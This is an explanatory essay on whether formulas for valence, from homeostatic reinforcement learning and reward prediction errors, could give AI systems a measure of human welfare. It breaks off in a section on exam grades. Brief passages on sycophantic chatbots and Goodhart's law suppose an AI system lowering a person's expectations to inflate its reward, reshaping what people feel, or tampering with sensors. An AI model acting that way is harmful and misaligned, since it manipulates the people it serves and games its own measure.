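# Whether computational theories of valence could let AI systems measure human welfare

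## What it would take to measure welfare from a theory of valence

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the person having it. A toothache has negative valence, and a cold drink on a hot day has positive valence. Several theories in neuroscience and machine learning give a formula for valence. One equates it with the reduction of bodily need, another with the difference between the reward a person received and the reward they expected, and a third with the success of the brain's predictions. If one of these formulas were right, a computer could in principle calculate how a person feels from measurements of their body, behaviour and surroundings. Some researchers hope an AI system could use the result as a measure of how well people are doing, or even as its objective.

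### Valence, its neighbours, and welfare

Fear of an approaching bear combines a fast, often unconscious judgement that the bear is dangerous, arousal (a racing heart and quickened breath), an urge to run, and an unpleasant feeling. The unpleasantness is the valence. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, takes this breakdown from the psychology of affect, and it explains why the other parts are poor substitutes for valence. Arousal is high in both joy and terror and low in both contentment and depression, so it doesn't show whether a feeling is pleasant. Behaviour can mislead too, since people stare at a gruesome road accident even though they find the sight horrible.

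An emotion combines valence with other components. A mood, such as cheerfulness or depression, also has valence but need not be about anything in particular. A preference is a ranking of options, and someone can prefer an hour in the dentist's chair to a month of toothache without enjoying either. Reward, in the machine-learning sense, is a number that a learning system adjusts its behaviour to increase, so we can say that a chess program has rewards without supposing that it feels them.

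Carruthers uses the word "valence" more widely and allows for valence that nobody feels, because a memory's pleasantness can draw attention to it before it becomes conscious. This makes it harder to infer feelings from brain activity. Even if a neural signal steers learning and attention as valence should, the person may not have felt anything.

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life is going for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes it from other kinds of value. For example, a gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. Welfare can be negative, as it is for someone in unending agony, and it can concern an afternoon or a whole life. Philosophers disagree about how much of it is valence. Hedonists hold that welfare is only the balance of pleasure over pain, while rival theories count the satisfaction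 of desires, or goods such as friendship and achievement. A welfare metric is a number computed from data to track a person's welfare. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare itself.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Two of the three formulas use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A trip to a bakery can illustrate these terms.

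Suppose a woman walks to a bakery every morning and eats a roll at the counter. The roll gives her 10 units of reward, and she has learned to expect it, so standing at the counter has an expected value of 10. She receives no reward at the door, one step earlier. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, standing at the door has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Small differences in the factor have large effects over long delays. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1.0 fifteen steps away is worth 0.86 at a factor of 0.99. At 0.9 it would be worth about 0.21, and at 0 an agent values only its immediate reward.

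One morning the roll is unusually good and worth 12. The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, here 12 − 10 = +2. A learner uses this error to correct its expectation. If she moves her expectation halfway toward the reward she received, she expects 11 from the counter the next day, and an equally good roll produces an error of only +1. Within a week the error is close to zero, although the rolls are still worth 12.

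Errors can also arise when nobody has eaten anything. The more general version, the temporal-difference error, counts news about the future along with the reward in hand:

δ = r + γ·V(next state) − V(present state)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the expected value of a state. If the woman reaches the door on an ordinary morning and finds that the bakery has closed for good, then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a learner can compute δ at every step, without waiting for the episode to end.

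These numbers are easily confused with pleasure, and a theory's implications depend heavily on which one it equates with valence. Carruthers distinguishes the pleasure of an outcome from the error. On his account, the brain compares how good the outcome feels with how good it expected the outcome to feel, and learns from the difference. If valence is the error itself, the tenth excellent roll in a row feels neither good nor bad, because by then the brain expects it to be excellent.

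### Why AI researchers want a formula

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and most of it uses preferences as a stand-in for those values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) calls this approach preferentist. Its adherents assume that a single number, a utility or reward, can represent what a person wants, and that a system can learn that number from the person's choices. Chatbots get much of their manner this way. Raters compare answers and pick the one they like better, and training makes similar answers more likely. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar et al., 2026) objects that people now ask these systems about their relationships and hard decisions, where the answer a user wants to hear often differs from the one that serves the user best.

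Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. In a separate trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal matters with the affirming chatbot for three weeks ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people, but the chatbot most people chose in the first study was the one whose users ended up less satisfied in the second.

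Money gives a similarly mixed signal. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked Facebook users how much they would want in return for leaving the site for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The economists then paid a random part of the group to leave, and those who left scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of subjective well-being than those who stayed. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller gains in mood from two large later trials, 0.060 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.041 for leaving Instagram. The price people put on Facebook suggests it was doing them a lot of good, while their own reports suggest it was doing them slight harm. The 2019 study leaves open which of the two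 should count. A formula for valence would not settle that either, though it would give the measurement of feelings a firmer basis.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) makes the classic case for separating decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. In its example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. An observer judging by his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good.

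People with normal memories make milder versions of this mistake. In one trial of an experiment, volunteers held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more. Asked which trial they would repeat, 69% of the 32 volunteers chose the longer one, apparently because it left a less unpleasant memory. This experiment and the toaster case both involve short, simple episodes, so they show that people's choices can fail to match their feelings, but not how often this happens.

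Asking people what they want gives a different answer from watching what they do. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds that reflected young adults' stated preferences differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than a random feed did. But asking isn't obviously better, since the cold-water volunteers were also stating a preference.

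A reinforcement learner also needs its goal expressed as a number. In the standard set-up that *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the environment supplies a single bounded reward at every time step, and the system learns whatever behaviour makes the expected sum of rewards largest. "Help people live well" is too vague to serve as that reward, and much of the appeal of a formula for valence is that it could, at least in principle. Worley's *Values, Valence, and Alignment* argues that valence is "in theory observable", so grounding human values in it would turn a problem of philosophy into one of neuroscience. Not all alignment researchers think such grounding is necessary. In a comment on Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), Rohin Shah pointed out that friends can be confused about human values and still be more or less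 aligned with one another.

### From a formula to a welfare score

Getting from a formula to a score for someone's welfare takes four steps, and a failure at any of them spoils the result.

First, the theory has to be correct, meaning that the quantity in its formula rises and falls with how the woman in the bakery feels. Someone then has to estimate the formula's variables for her. An observer can see the roll and perhaps a smile, but if the formula uses prediction errors, the observer also needs to know how good she expected the roll to be. A roll worth 12 gives an error of +2 if she expected 10 and −3 if she expected 15.

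Measuring welfare also requires a way to get from the valence of moments to how well a life is going. A woman in labour may be in severe pain and extremely happy, as Anderson and colleagues observe, and an athlete's worst hour in the gym may fall in one of their best months of the year. Users of the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than users of the other versions did. A metric that scored each conversation by the feeling it produced would therefore have favoured that chatbot, as the 54.6% did, and missed the drop in satisfaction with other people.

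Finally, the score has to remain an accurate measure of welfare when a system is rewarded for raising it. A system rewarded for the woman's positive prediction errors could tell her every evening that tomorrow's rolls will be poor, so that they turn out better than she expects.

### Five requirements

To get through all four steps, a valence-based metric must track what people feel, have a meaningful zero, give values that can be added over time and compared between people, and stay accurate when a system optimises for it.

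Kahneman and colleagues argue that feelings can be measured even though they are private, since the loudness of a noise is private too and psychologists measure it routinely. Reported intensity rises with the physical stimulus in an orderly way that is similar from person to person, and the same is true of the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. Facial expressions and other bodily signs provide a second measure, though they agree imperfectly with people's reports. The demanding tests are those in which the feeling changes while the stimulus stays the same. For example, people enjoy a wine more when they expect it to taste good, and a formula that took only the wine as its input would not capture the difference.

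Without a zero point, nobody can tell whether an extra hour of some experience makes a life better or worse. A happiness rating from 0 to 10 does not provide one, because 0 on that scale means misery rather than neutrality. Kahneman and colleagues think experience itself provides the zero. Someone who puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. Different stimuli can therefore produce the same neutral feeling, and Kahneman and colleagues think pleasure and distress work the same way.

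Carruthers denies that positive and negative valence lie on a single dimension organised around a midpoint, because largely distinct brain networks process them. This view is closer than it looks to that of Kahneman and colleagues, who also describe two separate scales that meet at a neutral point, and Carruthers accepts that people can weigh pleasures against pains. The main difficulty is with mixed states. An hour of delight and pain might net out at zero, and a formula that yields one signed number cannot distinguish it from an hour of nothing much. The formula's zero may also fail to mark a neutral experience. A prediction error, for example, is zero whenever things go as expected, including when a pain is exactly as bad as expected.

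For addition over time there is a proof. Kahneman and colleagues start from three axioms:

1. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience leaves its total unchanged.
2. Raising the feeling at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

If u(t) is how good the person feels at time t, these axioms hold exactly when one can rank experiences by

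total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where v is some function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0. If equal differences on the scale of u also mean equal differences in feeling, v drops out and the total is simply the area under the curve.

The result implies that the order of events doesn't matter, but some philosophers hold that a life that improves is better than one that declines through the same moments in reverse. The result also requires the scale to keep the same calibration throughout, which Kahneman and colleagues concede probably fails between a person's infancy and adulthood. Their integral weights every moment equally, whereas the "value" that a reinforcement learner computes discounts future rewards. That value would therefore not measure welfare even if each unit of reward were a unit of pleasure.

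A doctor comparing two sedatives on one patient doesn't need to compare welfare between people, but a system that serves several people and has to decide whom to help does. The best evidence for such comparisons in *Back to Bentham?* comes from colonoscopies, which are painful examinations of the bowel. An observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and a summary of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements. That suggests people use pain scales in roughly the same way, but it doesn't rule out that one patient feels everything twice as strongly as another while grimacing and reporting the same.

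A metric could meet the first four requirements in ordinary life and still fail the fifth, because a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it (Goodhart's law). *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that the more power an AI system has over what people want, the less can be inferred about their welfare from their choices, and the greater the need for independent measures of well-being. A valence metric is a natural candidate, but a system that can reshape what people want can probably also reshape what they expect and feel, and it may be able to gain access to the sensors.

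## Homeostatic reinforcement learning: value as the reduction of bodily need

A bread roll is worth more to someone who skipped breakfast than to someone who has just eaten. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't explain this, because the designer of a model decides what counts as a reward and how large it is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal internal state. Homeostasis is the process by which organisms keep temperature, blood sugar and similar variables within narrow bounds. Their proposal combines reinforcement learning with the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

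This is a theory of reward, the quantity that shapes behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin treat "reward", "reinforcer" and "economic utility" as equivalent terms, and they don't claim that pleasure consists of a fall in bodily need. Reading their formula as a theory of felt valence goes beyond what they claim. Some researchers who build artificial agents have come close to that reading by associating a fall in drive with joy, according to the survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017).

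### From bodily state to reward

Keramati and Gutkin represent the body's condition as a point in a space with one axis for each regulated variable, such as temperature, glucose or the concentration of salt in the blood. A state is then a list of numbers, H = (h₁, h₂, …), and the setpoint H* = (h₁*, h₂*, …) is the ideal state. They call the distance between the two the drive:

D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

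To calculate it, one takes the shortfall or excess in each variable, raises it to the power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root. If n and m are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. An outcome K, such as a meal, moves the body from H to H + K, and its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the woman from the bakery has only one need, energy, with a setpoint of 100, and that her drive is |100 − h|, where h is her energy level. At a level of 60, her drive is 40. A meal that adds 40 brings her drive to zero, for a reward of +40. If she eats the same meal at a level of 90, her energy rises to 130, her drive goes from 10 to 30, and the reward is −20.

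Keramati and Gutkin prefer exponents with n > m > 1, which make the drive rise more and more steeply away from the setpoint. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. A snack that adds 10 units is then worth 700 to the woman when she is 40 units short of food (1,600 − 900) but only 300 when she is 20 short. If she is 40 units short of both food and water, the snack's value drops to about 427, so a strong thirst makes food less rewarding. The same exponents also make her cautious. When she is 40 units short of food alone, she values the certain snack at 700 and an even chance of a double portion or nothing at 600 on average.

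Digestion is too slow for the brain to base reward on how much a meal has reduced the drive. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain immediately estimates the reduction from the food's taste and smell, and computes the reward from this estimate. The body still changes by the true amount, so if the estimate is too high, an animal can find something rewarding that does nothing for its needs.

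### Why the theory needs discounting

Keramati and Gutkin's central theorem is that the same behaviour maximises reward and keeps the body as close as possible to its setpoint, provided that the animal discounts future rewards.

The proof takes a few lines. Consider a path along which the drive takes the values D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, until the body reaches the setpoint and the drive is zero. With a discount factor γ, the rewards along the path add up to

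(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once with a minus sign at the end of a step and once with a plus sign at the start of the next, where it carries one more factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is the same whatever the animal does, and the last bracket is the discounted sum of the animal's deviations from the setpoint. When γ is below 1, a path with smaller deviations therefore yields more reward. When γ equals 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero, so the bracket adds nothing and every path that ends at the setpoint yields D₀.

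The woman with an energy level of 60 gets a reward of +40 if she eats at once. If she first starves until her level is 20, her drive rises from 40 to 80, for a reward of −40. A large meal then takes her drive from 80 to zero, for a reward of +80. The total is −40 + 80 = +40, the same as before. With a discount factor of 0.9, the meal counts for 72 because it comes one step later, and the total is 32. The formula gives the same figure, 40 − 0.1 × 80 = 32. If she stays at 20 and eats ten steps after the fall, the discounted total is about −12, while the undiscounted total is still +40 however long she waits.

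*eLife* published the reviewers' objections alongside Keramati and Gutkin's paper. One reviewer argued that discounting solves a problem that exists only in the formalism. A body that has reached 45°C can't return to 37°C, so no real animal could offset the first change with the second. The reviewer thought the uncertainty of the future was a much more plausible reason for discounting. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation but kept the formal argument. They also added a simulation in which an agent learned by trial and error to stay near its setpoint. The agent started 30 units from the setpoint and, over a million trials, never strayed more than 40 units from it.

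The reviewer is right about lethal extremes, but people do recover from hunger, cold and loneliness, and the cancellation does occur in those cases. A later review correctly observed that the equivalence between reward and stability follows from the way the paper defines drive, so the theorem provides no evidence that brains use that definition.

### Scoring changes or scoring levels

This cancellation happens with any measure defined as the change in a quantity, not just hunger. The sum of the changes over a period equals the quantity at the end minus the quantity at the start, regardless of what happened in between. For example, a year of deposits and withdrawals adds up to the closing bank balance minus the opening one.

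A welfare metric has a serious defect if it defines valence as the rate at which a person's drive falls and welfare as the sum of valence over time, as in the integral of Kahneman and colleagues. A person's welfare over a year is then their drive on 1 January minus their drive on 31 December. Two people who start the year equally hungry and end it equally well fed get the same score, even if one of them starved from February to November.

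Discounting separates the two cases because it makes the total depend on the level of the drive at every step, not just at the start and end. Apart from the fixed starting value, the total is the discounted sum of those levels multiplied by −(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The size of the correction therefore depends on γ. At 0.99, starving for one step before eating scores 39.2, barely less than the 40 for eating at once. Discounting also makes a month of hunger early in the period count for more than the same month later on, which is hard to justify in a measure of how well someone's year went.

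One could therefore score the level directly, with each moment counting as −D. If the woman eats at once, every later moment scores 0. One step at an energy level of 20 scores −80, and ten steps total −800, so the total reflects the full length of her hunger. But the best possible score is now zero, which is what someone who is fed, warm and rested gets, and pleasure appears only as the absence of need. Adding a constant would allow positive scores, but there is no basis in the theory for choosing one constant over another, and the choice would determine whether an ordinary day counts as good or bad.

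Ordinary experience gives some support to each method. Hunger is unpleasant for as long as it lasts, which supports scoring the level of drive. The first bites of a meal can be delightful while the body is still far short of its setpoint, which supports scoring the change in drive. A formula could include both, weighting the current drive and its rate of fall separately. Even then, the changes would cancel out over any period that starts and ends in the same state, so only the levels would affect the total.

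The cancellation requires gains and losses to have equal weight. If a rise in drive hurts twice as much as an equal fall pleases, starving and then eating gives −80 + 80 = 0, while eating at once still gives +40. The theory includes no such extra weight on losses, so someone would have to estimate it from people's reports.

Rewarding changes in drive seems to work better for training artificial agents. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards in simulation and got the best results by rewarding the difference in drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) relates this definition to reward shaping, a technique that speeds up learning by adding intermediate rewards for progress. A reward for progress arrives at the step where an action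 helped, which probably makes it easier to learn from, but a reward that helps an agent learn may not record how long someone has been hungry.

### Evidence from animals

In a progressive-ratio experiment, a rat has to press a lever more times for each successive reward, until it gives up. Rats keep going longer for larger portions and when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin's formula reproduces both findings, but they chose the exponents to produce them, and almost any theory of motivation would predict that hungry animals work harder for food. When a reviewer complained that the results came from tuning free parameters, Keramati and Gutkin responded with a list of predictions that could fail. For example, a portion big enough to overshoot the setpoint should be worth less than a smaller one, and a sudden cut in portion size should cause a brief burst of lever pressing.

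An experiment with alcohol is a harder test of drive reduction. Ethanol lowers body temperature. When animals received a daily injection after a distinctive cue, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The animals had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Hull's theory can't explain why an animal at a normal temperature would move away from its setpoint, but in Keramati and Gutkin's version the early warming is worthwhile because it prevents a larger deviation later. Their simulated agents learned to do the same.

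In experiments from 1969 that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected it and introduced a yellow key, which delivered water by mouth to one group and the same amount through a stomach tube to the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst went away. The second group never switched, although the water would have met their need equally well. When the experimenters combined the two routes in different proportions, animals stopped working once they had received a certain total, regardless of the route. Water by tube therefore satisfied thirst without rewarding the action that produced it.

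Keramati and Gutkin explain this with their assumption about taste. Water that bypasses the mouth has no taste, so the animal estimates its benefit at zero. They propose that saccharin causes the opposite error. It tastes sweet, so the animal overestimates its benefit and finds it rewarding even though it doesn't reduce any need. They didn't test the saccharin explanation, and it leaves open why animals wouldn't eventually learn that the estimate is wrong.

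Other researchers place the reward later in the process. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, argue that the signal that keeps food rewarding arises inside the body during digestion, and that taste is an earlier, secondary signal. In a 2022 experiment cited in Yoshida and colleagues' overview, mice learned to prefer fluids according to how well the fluids rehydrated them, which supports this view. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues instead that food delivered straight to the stomach doesn't reinforce actions unless the volumes are large, partly because the effect comes too slowly, and that the gut influences preferences by changing the reward value of flavours. Both sides accept that the body's needs shape reward, but their disagreement matters for valence because people are aware of flavours and mostly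 unaware of digestion.

The closest comparison between the model and the brain involves salt. Rats normally avoid very salty water, but they drink it eagerly when their bodies lack sodium. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to the choices sodium-depleted rats made between sodium and potassium salts. They then compared its reward prediction errors with earlier recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. Both the simulated errors and the recorded dopamine responses were larger for the first five squirts of salty water than for the last five. Both were also strong for lithium chloride, which tastes like table salt but does nothing for a sodium shortage, but not for potassium chloride.

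The recordings came from only five or six rats, and Duriez and colleagues rescaled both sets of numbers before comparing them. With so few animals, the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence of a match. In the researchers' simulations, rats with access only to lithium learned to stop drinking it, but no experiment has tested this yet. They also say it remains unclear how to observe the drive itself, as opposed to the state of the body.

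Recent versions of the theory use deep learning and much richer simulated bodies. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged virtual animal with eight joints to look for red and blue food that supplied two imaginary nutrients. Its reward was the fall in its distance from the setpoint, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. It learned to walk and forage, and the researchers changed its metabolism to reproduce three ways in which real animals compromise when the available food has the wrong balance of nutrients. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) extends the theory to agents that regulate themselves continuously instead of in separate steps. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* applies the model to a human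 condition, but its results also come from simulations, in which the researchers raised or lowered the agents' sensitivity to their own bodily state. This work shows that drive reduction is enough to produce complicated, lifelike behaviour, but it can't show that animals work the same way and has no bearing on what they feel.

### Whether people feel the reward

A hot drink is more welcome on a winter's day than in midsummer, as one of Keramati and Gutkin's reviewers remarked. That fits the view that valence is drive reduction, but an experiment on yoghurt suggests that the two do not always match.

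Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, gave 52 volunteers two flavours of low-fat yoghurt to eat at home on alternate days. One flavour contained 102 extra kilocalories from maltodextrin, a bland carbohydrate. The other contained a thickener with almost no calories, chosen after tests in which tasters couldn't tell the two apart. Afterwards the volunteers ate relatively more of the flavour that had come with the calories, but they did not rate it as more pleasant. A second study, of 61 people who had obesity, had undergone weight-loss surgery or were healthy controls, found the same two results.

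The hidden calories changed what people ate without a detectable change in how much they enjoyed it. An AI system that used caloric benefit to measure pleasure would have inferred that the volunteers enjoyed the richer yoghurt more, which they didn't report. However, the effect on eating was modest and came from the people who had initially eaten less of the flavour in question, and a rating scale can miss a small change in pleasure. Some earlier experiments with flavoured drinks found that added calories made people like a flavour slightly more. The study also compared two flavours rather than two levels of hunger, so it doesn't contradict the observation about hot drinks.

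*In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) draws on this and related work to make a stronger claim. It argues that the gut signals that sustain food reward are largely subliminal, and that consciously enjoying a flavour is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a food rewarding. If this is right, homeostatic reinforcement learning could be a good theory of why people eat but a poor one of how eating feels. Directly testing how well it explains the feeling would require an estimate of a person's drive that doesn't rely on their behaviour, together with their reports of how they feel as the drive changes, which none of the animal experiments could provide.

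### Curiosity, music, grief and friendship

A welfare metric has to cover more than food, water and warmth. Keramati and Gutkin state that their theory applies only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and they describe novelty and social rewards as a key challenge for the future.

Reading about volcanoes for an afternoon doesn't restore any known bodily variable. Engineers who want curious machines usually add a separate reward for unexplored situations or surprising results, which Yoshida and colleagues regard as a complement to homeostatic reward. This works for a robot, but it means that value is no longer defined only by the reduction of need.

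Music is harder still, since a person who lacks nothing can enjoy a song. Keramati and Gutkin ran into a similar difficulty with food, because people go on eating very tasty things when they are no longer hungry. To reproduce this, they added a term T to the reward for such foods:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Simulated agents given ordinary food settled at the setpoint, and those given tastier food settled above it. T stands for a reward unrelated to need, and the theory doesn't explain where it comes from or how large it should be. The pleasure of music would have to consist entirely of T. In a long-run sum of rewards, the drive-reduction parts cancel while T accumulates with every treat, so most of the total pleasure would come from the term the theory doesn't explain.

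Grief shows the weakness of scoring changes in drive. Suppose companionship is a regulated variable and a woman's husband dies. Her drive jumps, which gives one large negative reward. If it then stays high for a year, each day of that year scores zero. If her setpoint slowly falls as she gets used to living alone, her drive falls too, and the formula scores this as a gain. Scoring the level of drive better reflects how long grief lasts. But she misses a particular person, and the level of drive doesn't explain why a visit from a friendly neighbour, which supplies companionship, fails to relieve her grief the way bread relieves hunger.

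Friendship also involves caring how someone else is doing. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, only one of which had access to food. At each step, this agent could eat the food or pass it to its partner. When its reward depended only on its own energy, it almost never shared, even if it could see that its partner was hungry. It learned to share only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own. The formula can thus include concern for others, but in this model the designers added that concern, and it did not arise from the agent's need to regulate its own body.

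Defenders of the theory reply that setpoints don't have to be physiological. The evidence for this in Yoshida and colleagues' overview varies considerably by case. For money, they cite a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set themselves financial goals, which act as setpoints. For social contact, they cite experiments on mice. One identified a circuit in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates hunger and thirst, which appears to keep the amount of social contact in balance. Another found that dopamine neurons respond to the difference between expected and actual social interaction. These results make it plausible that mammals need company, but they concern contact in general, not attachment to one individual.

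If any goal can have a setpoint, a theorist can explain every pleasure after the fact by supposing that the person was short of whatever they enjoyed. Body temperature avoids this problem because physiologists can observe which temperature the body defends, through responses such as shivering and sweating, without asking what the person likes. A setpoint for wealth, music or friendship would need a similar independent measurement before anyone could use it to calculate how a person feels.

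## Reward prediction errors and ratings of momentary happiness

The idea that valence is the reward prediction error is easier to test than drive reduction, because in a gambling game the experimenter knows exactly what a player can win and can ask every minute or so how the player feels. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues ran such a game in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014) and found an equation that predicts the answers fairly well. The equation has since become the standard model in laboratory studies of mood.

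The equation predicts momentary happiness, which is how happy a person says they are right now. Life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, is a different quantity.

### The happiness equation

In the game, a player repeatedly chooses between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The equation for the player's happiness after trial t is

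Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

where each sum runs over all trials j from the first to the present one. The terms are as follows:

- w₀ is the player's baseline, the happiness the equation predicts when nothing in the game affects it.
- CR is the certain reward, the amount the player received by taking the safe option.
- EV is the expected value of a gamble the player took, meaning the average of its two outcomes.
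- RPE is the reward prediction error, meaning what the gamble paid minus its expected value.
- γ is the forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes older trials count for less.

EV and RPE are zero for a trial when the player chooses the safe option, and CR is zero when the player gambles. The researchers estimate γ and the weights w₀ to w₃ from each player's ratings.

Suppose a player has a baseline of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with w₂ = 4 and w₃ = 7 points per pound and a forgetting factor of 0.6. On the first trial, she takes a gamble that pays either £2 or nothing, with an expected value of £1. If she wins, the prediction error is +£1 and her happiness is 50 + 4 + 7 = 61. If she loses, the prediction error is −£1 and her happiness is 50 + 4 − 7 = 47. If she wins and then takes a safe option worth £0, her happiness falls to 50 + 0.6 × 11 = 56.6. After another such trial,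 it falls to about 54.

Expectations enter the equation twice, because the prediction error also contains the expected value. If R is what the gamble paid, its total contribution is

w₂·EV + w₃·(R − EV) = w₃·R − (w₃ − w₂)·EV

In the example this equals 7R − 3EV. Looking forward to a good gamble makes the player happier, but the same expectation lowers happiness by a larger amount when the outcome arrives. If the two weights were equal, the expected value would cancel and only payoffs would affect happiness. If w₂ were zero, gambles would affect happiness only through prediction errors. Comparing the two weights therefore shows whether expectations have a net effect on happiness and whether they raise or lower it.

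In the equation, prediction error is only one of several influences on happiness. An excellent roll that the woman in the bakery fully expects is much like a certain reward, so it still adds to her happiness through w₁. Over a long period, the prediction errors of someone with accurate expectations average out to zero, so their average happiness depends on their baseline, their certain rewards and the expected values of their gambles.

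### Gambling in a scanner and on phones

Rutledge and colleagues gave 26 people £20 each and scanned their brains while they made 150 choices. Some trials offered a sure gain or a gamble between a larger gain and nothing, and others offered the same choice with losses. In the rest, participants chose between nothing and a gamble that could bring a gain or a loss. No prize exceeded £3. After every two or three choices, participants moved a cursor along a line from "very unhappy" to "very happy".

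With these small stakes, happiness ratings changed by about 17 points out of 100 from one to the next. By the end, the players had an average of £28.51, but they were no happier than at the start (54 at the end and 60 at the start, a difference that could be due to chance). The equation can explain this because it makes happiness depend on recent events, not total earnings. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a pound won just now.

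On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings (r² = 0.47). All three weights were positive, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values. Higher expectations therefore reduced happiness overall. By the same logic, passengers who have just heard that their flight might be delayed by six hours should be pleased to learn that the delay is only one hour.

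To check whether players were reporting how well they were doing instead of how they felt, the researchers ran a version that kept the player's earnings on the screen throughout, and the weights showed the same pattern. In another version, players were told after half of the gambles that the outcome had been added to their total, but not what it was. Choosing a gamble with a higher expected value made players happier even when they never learned the result, which supports a separate role for expectations. However, a model with prediction errors explained only slightly more of the variation than a model with plain payoffs in their place (medians of 43% and 39%). These experiments were also not fully independent of the original scanner study, since all 21 people in the hidden-outcome version and half of the 22 in the other had already taken part in it.

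A phone game provided a much larger sample of 18,420 anonymous, unpaid players, who each made 30 choices for points and rated their happiness 12 times. Rutledge and colleagues divided the players into 92 groups. All three weights were positive in every group, and the weight on prediction errors exceeded the weight on expected values in 91 of them. Five free parameters are a lot to estimate from 12 ratings, so another analysis is more convincing. It fitted a single set of weights to the first rating each player gave after making a choice, and those weights showed the same pattern.

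The researchers also used the weights from the scanner study to predict ratings in the other three experiments. The fit was worse (a median r² of at least 0.23), but it better indicates how the equation performs when it hasn't been tuned to the person.

In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) repeated the behavioural experiment after preregistering it, which means committing to their methods and analyses in advance. They mostly confirmed the original results. They found no links between personality traits and how people responded to rewards and punishments.

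### Exam grades

Because points in a phone game have no consequences for the player's life, Villano, Otto and colleagues (2020) studied 249 psychology students waiting for midterm exam grades. Shortly after each exam, the students predicted their grade. After the students saw their actual grade, the researchers texted them a short survey about their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours. The researchers developed their model on 93 of the students and tested it on the other 156.

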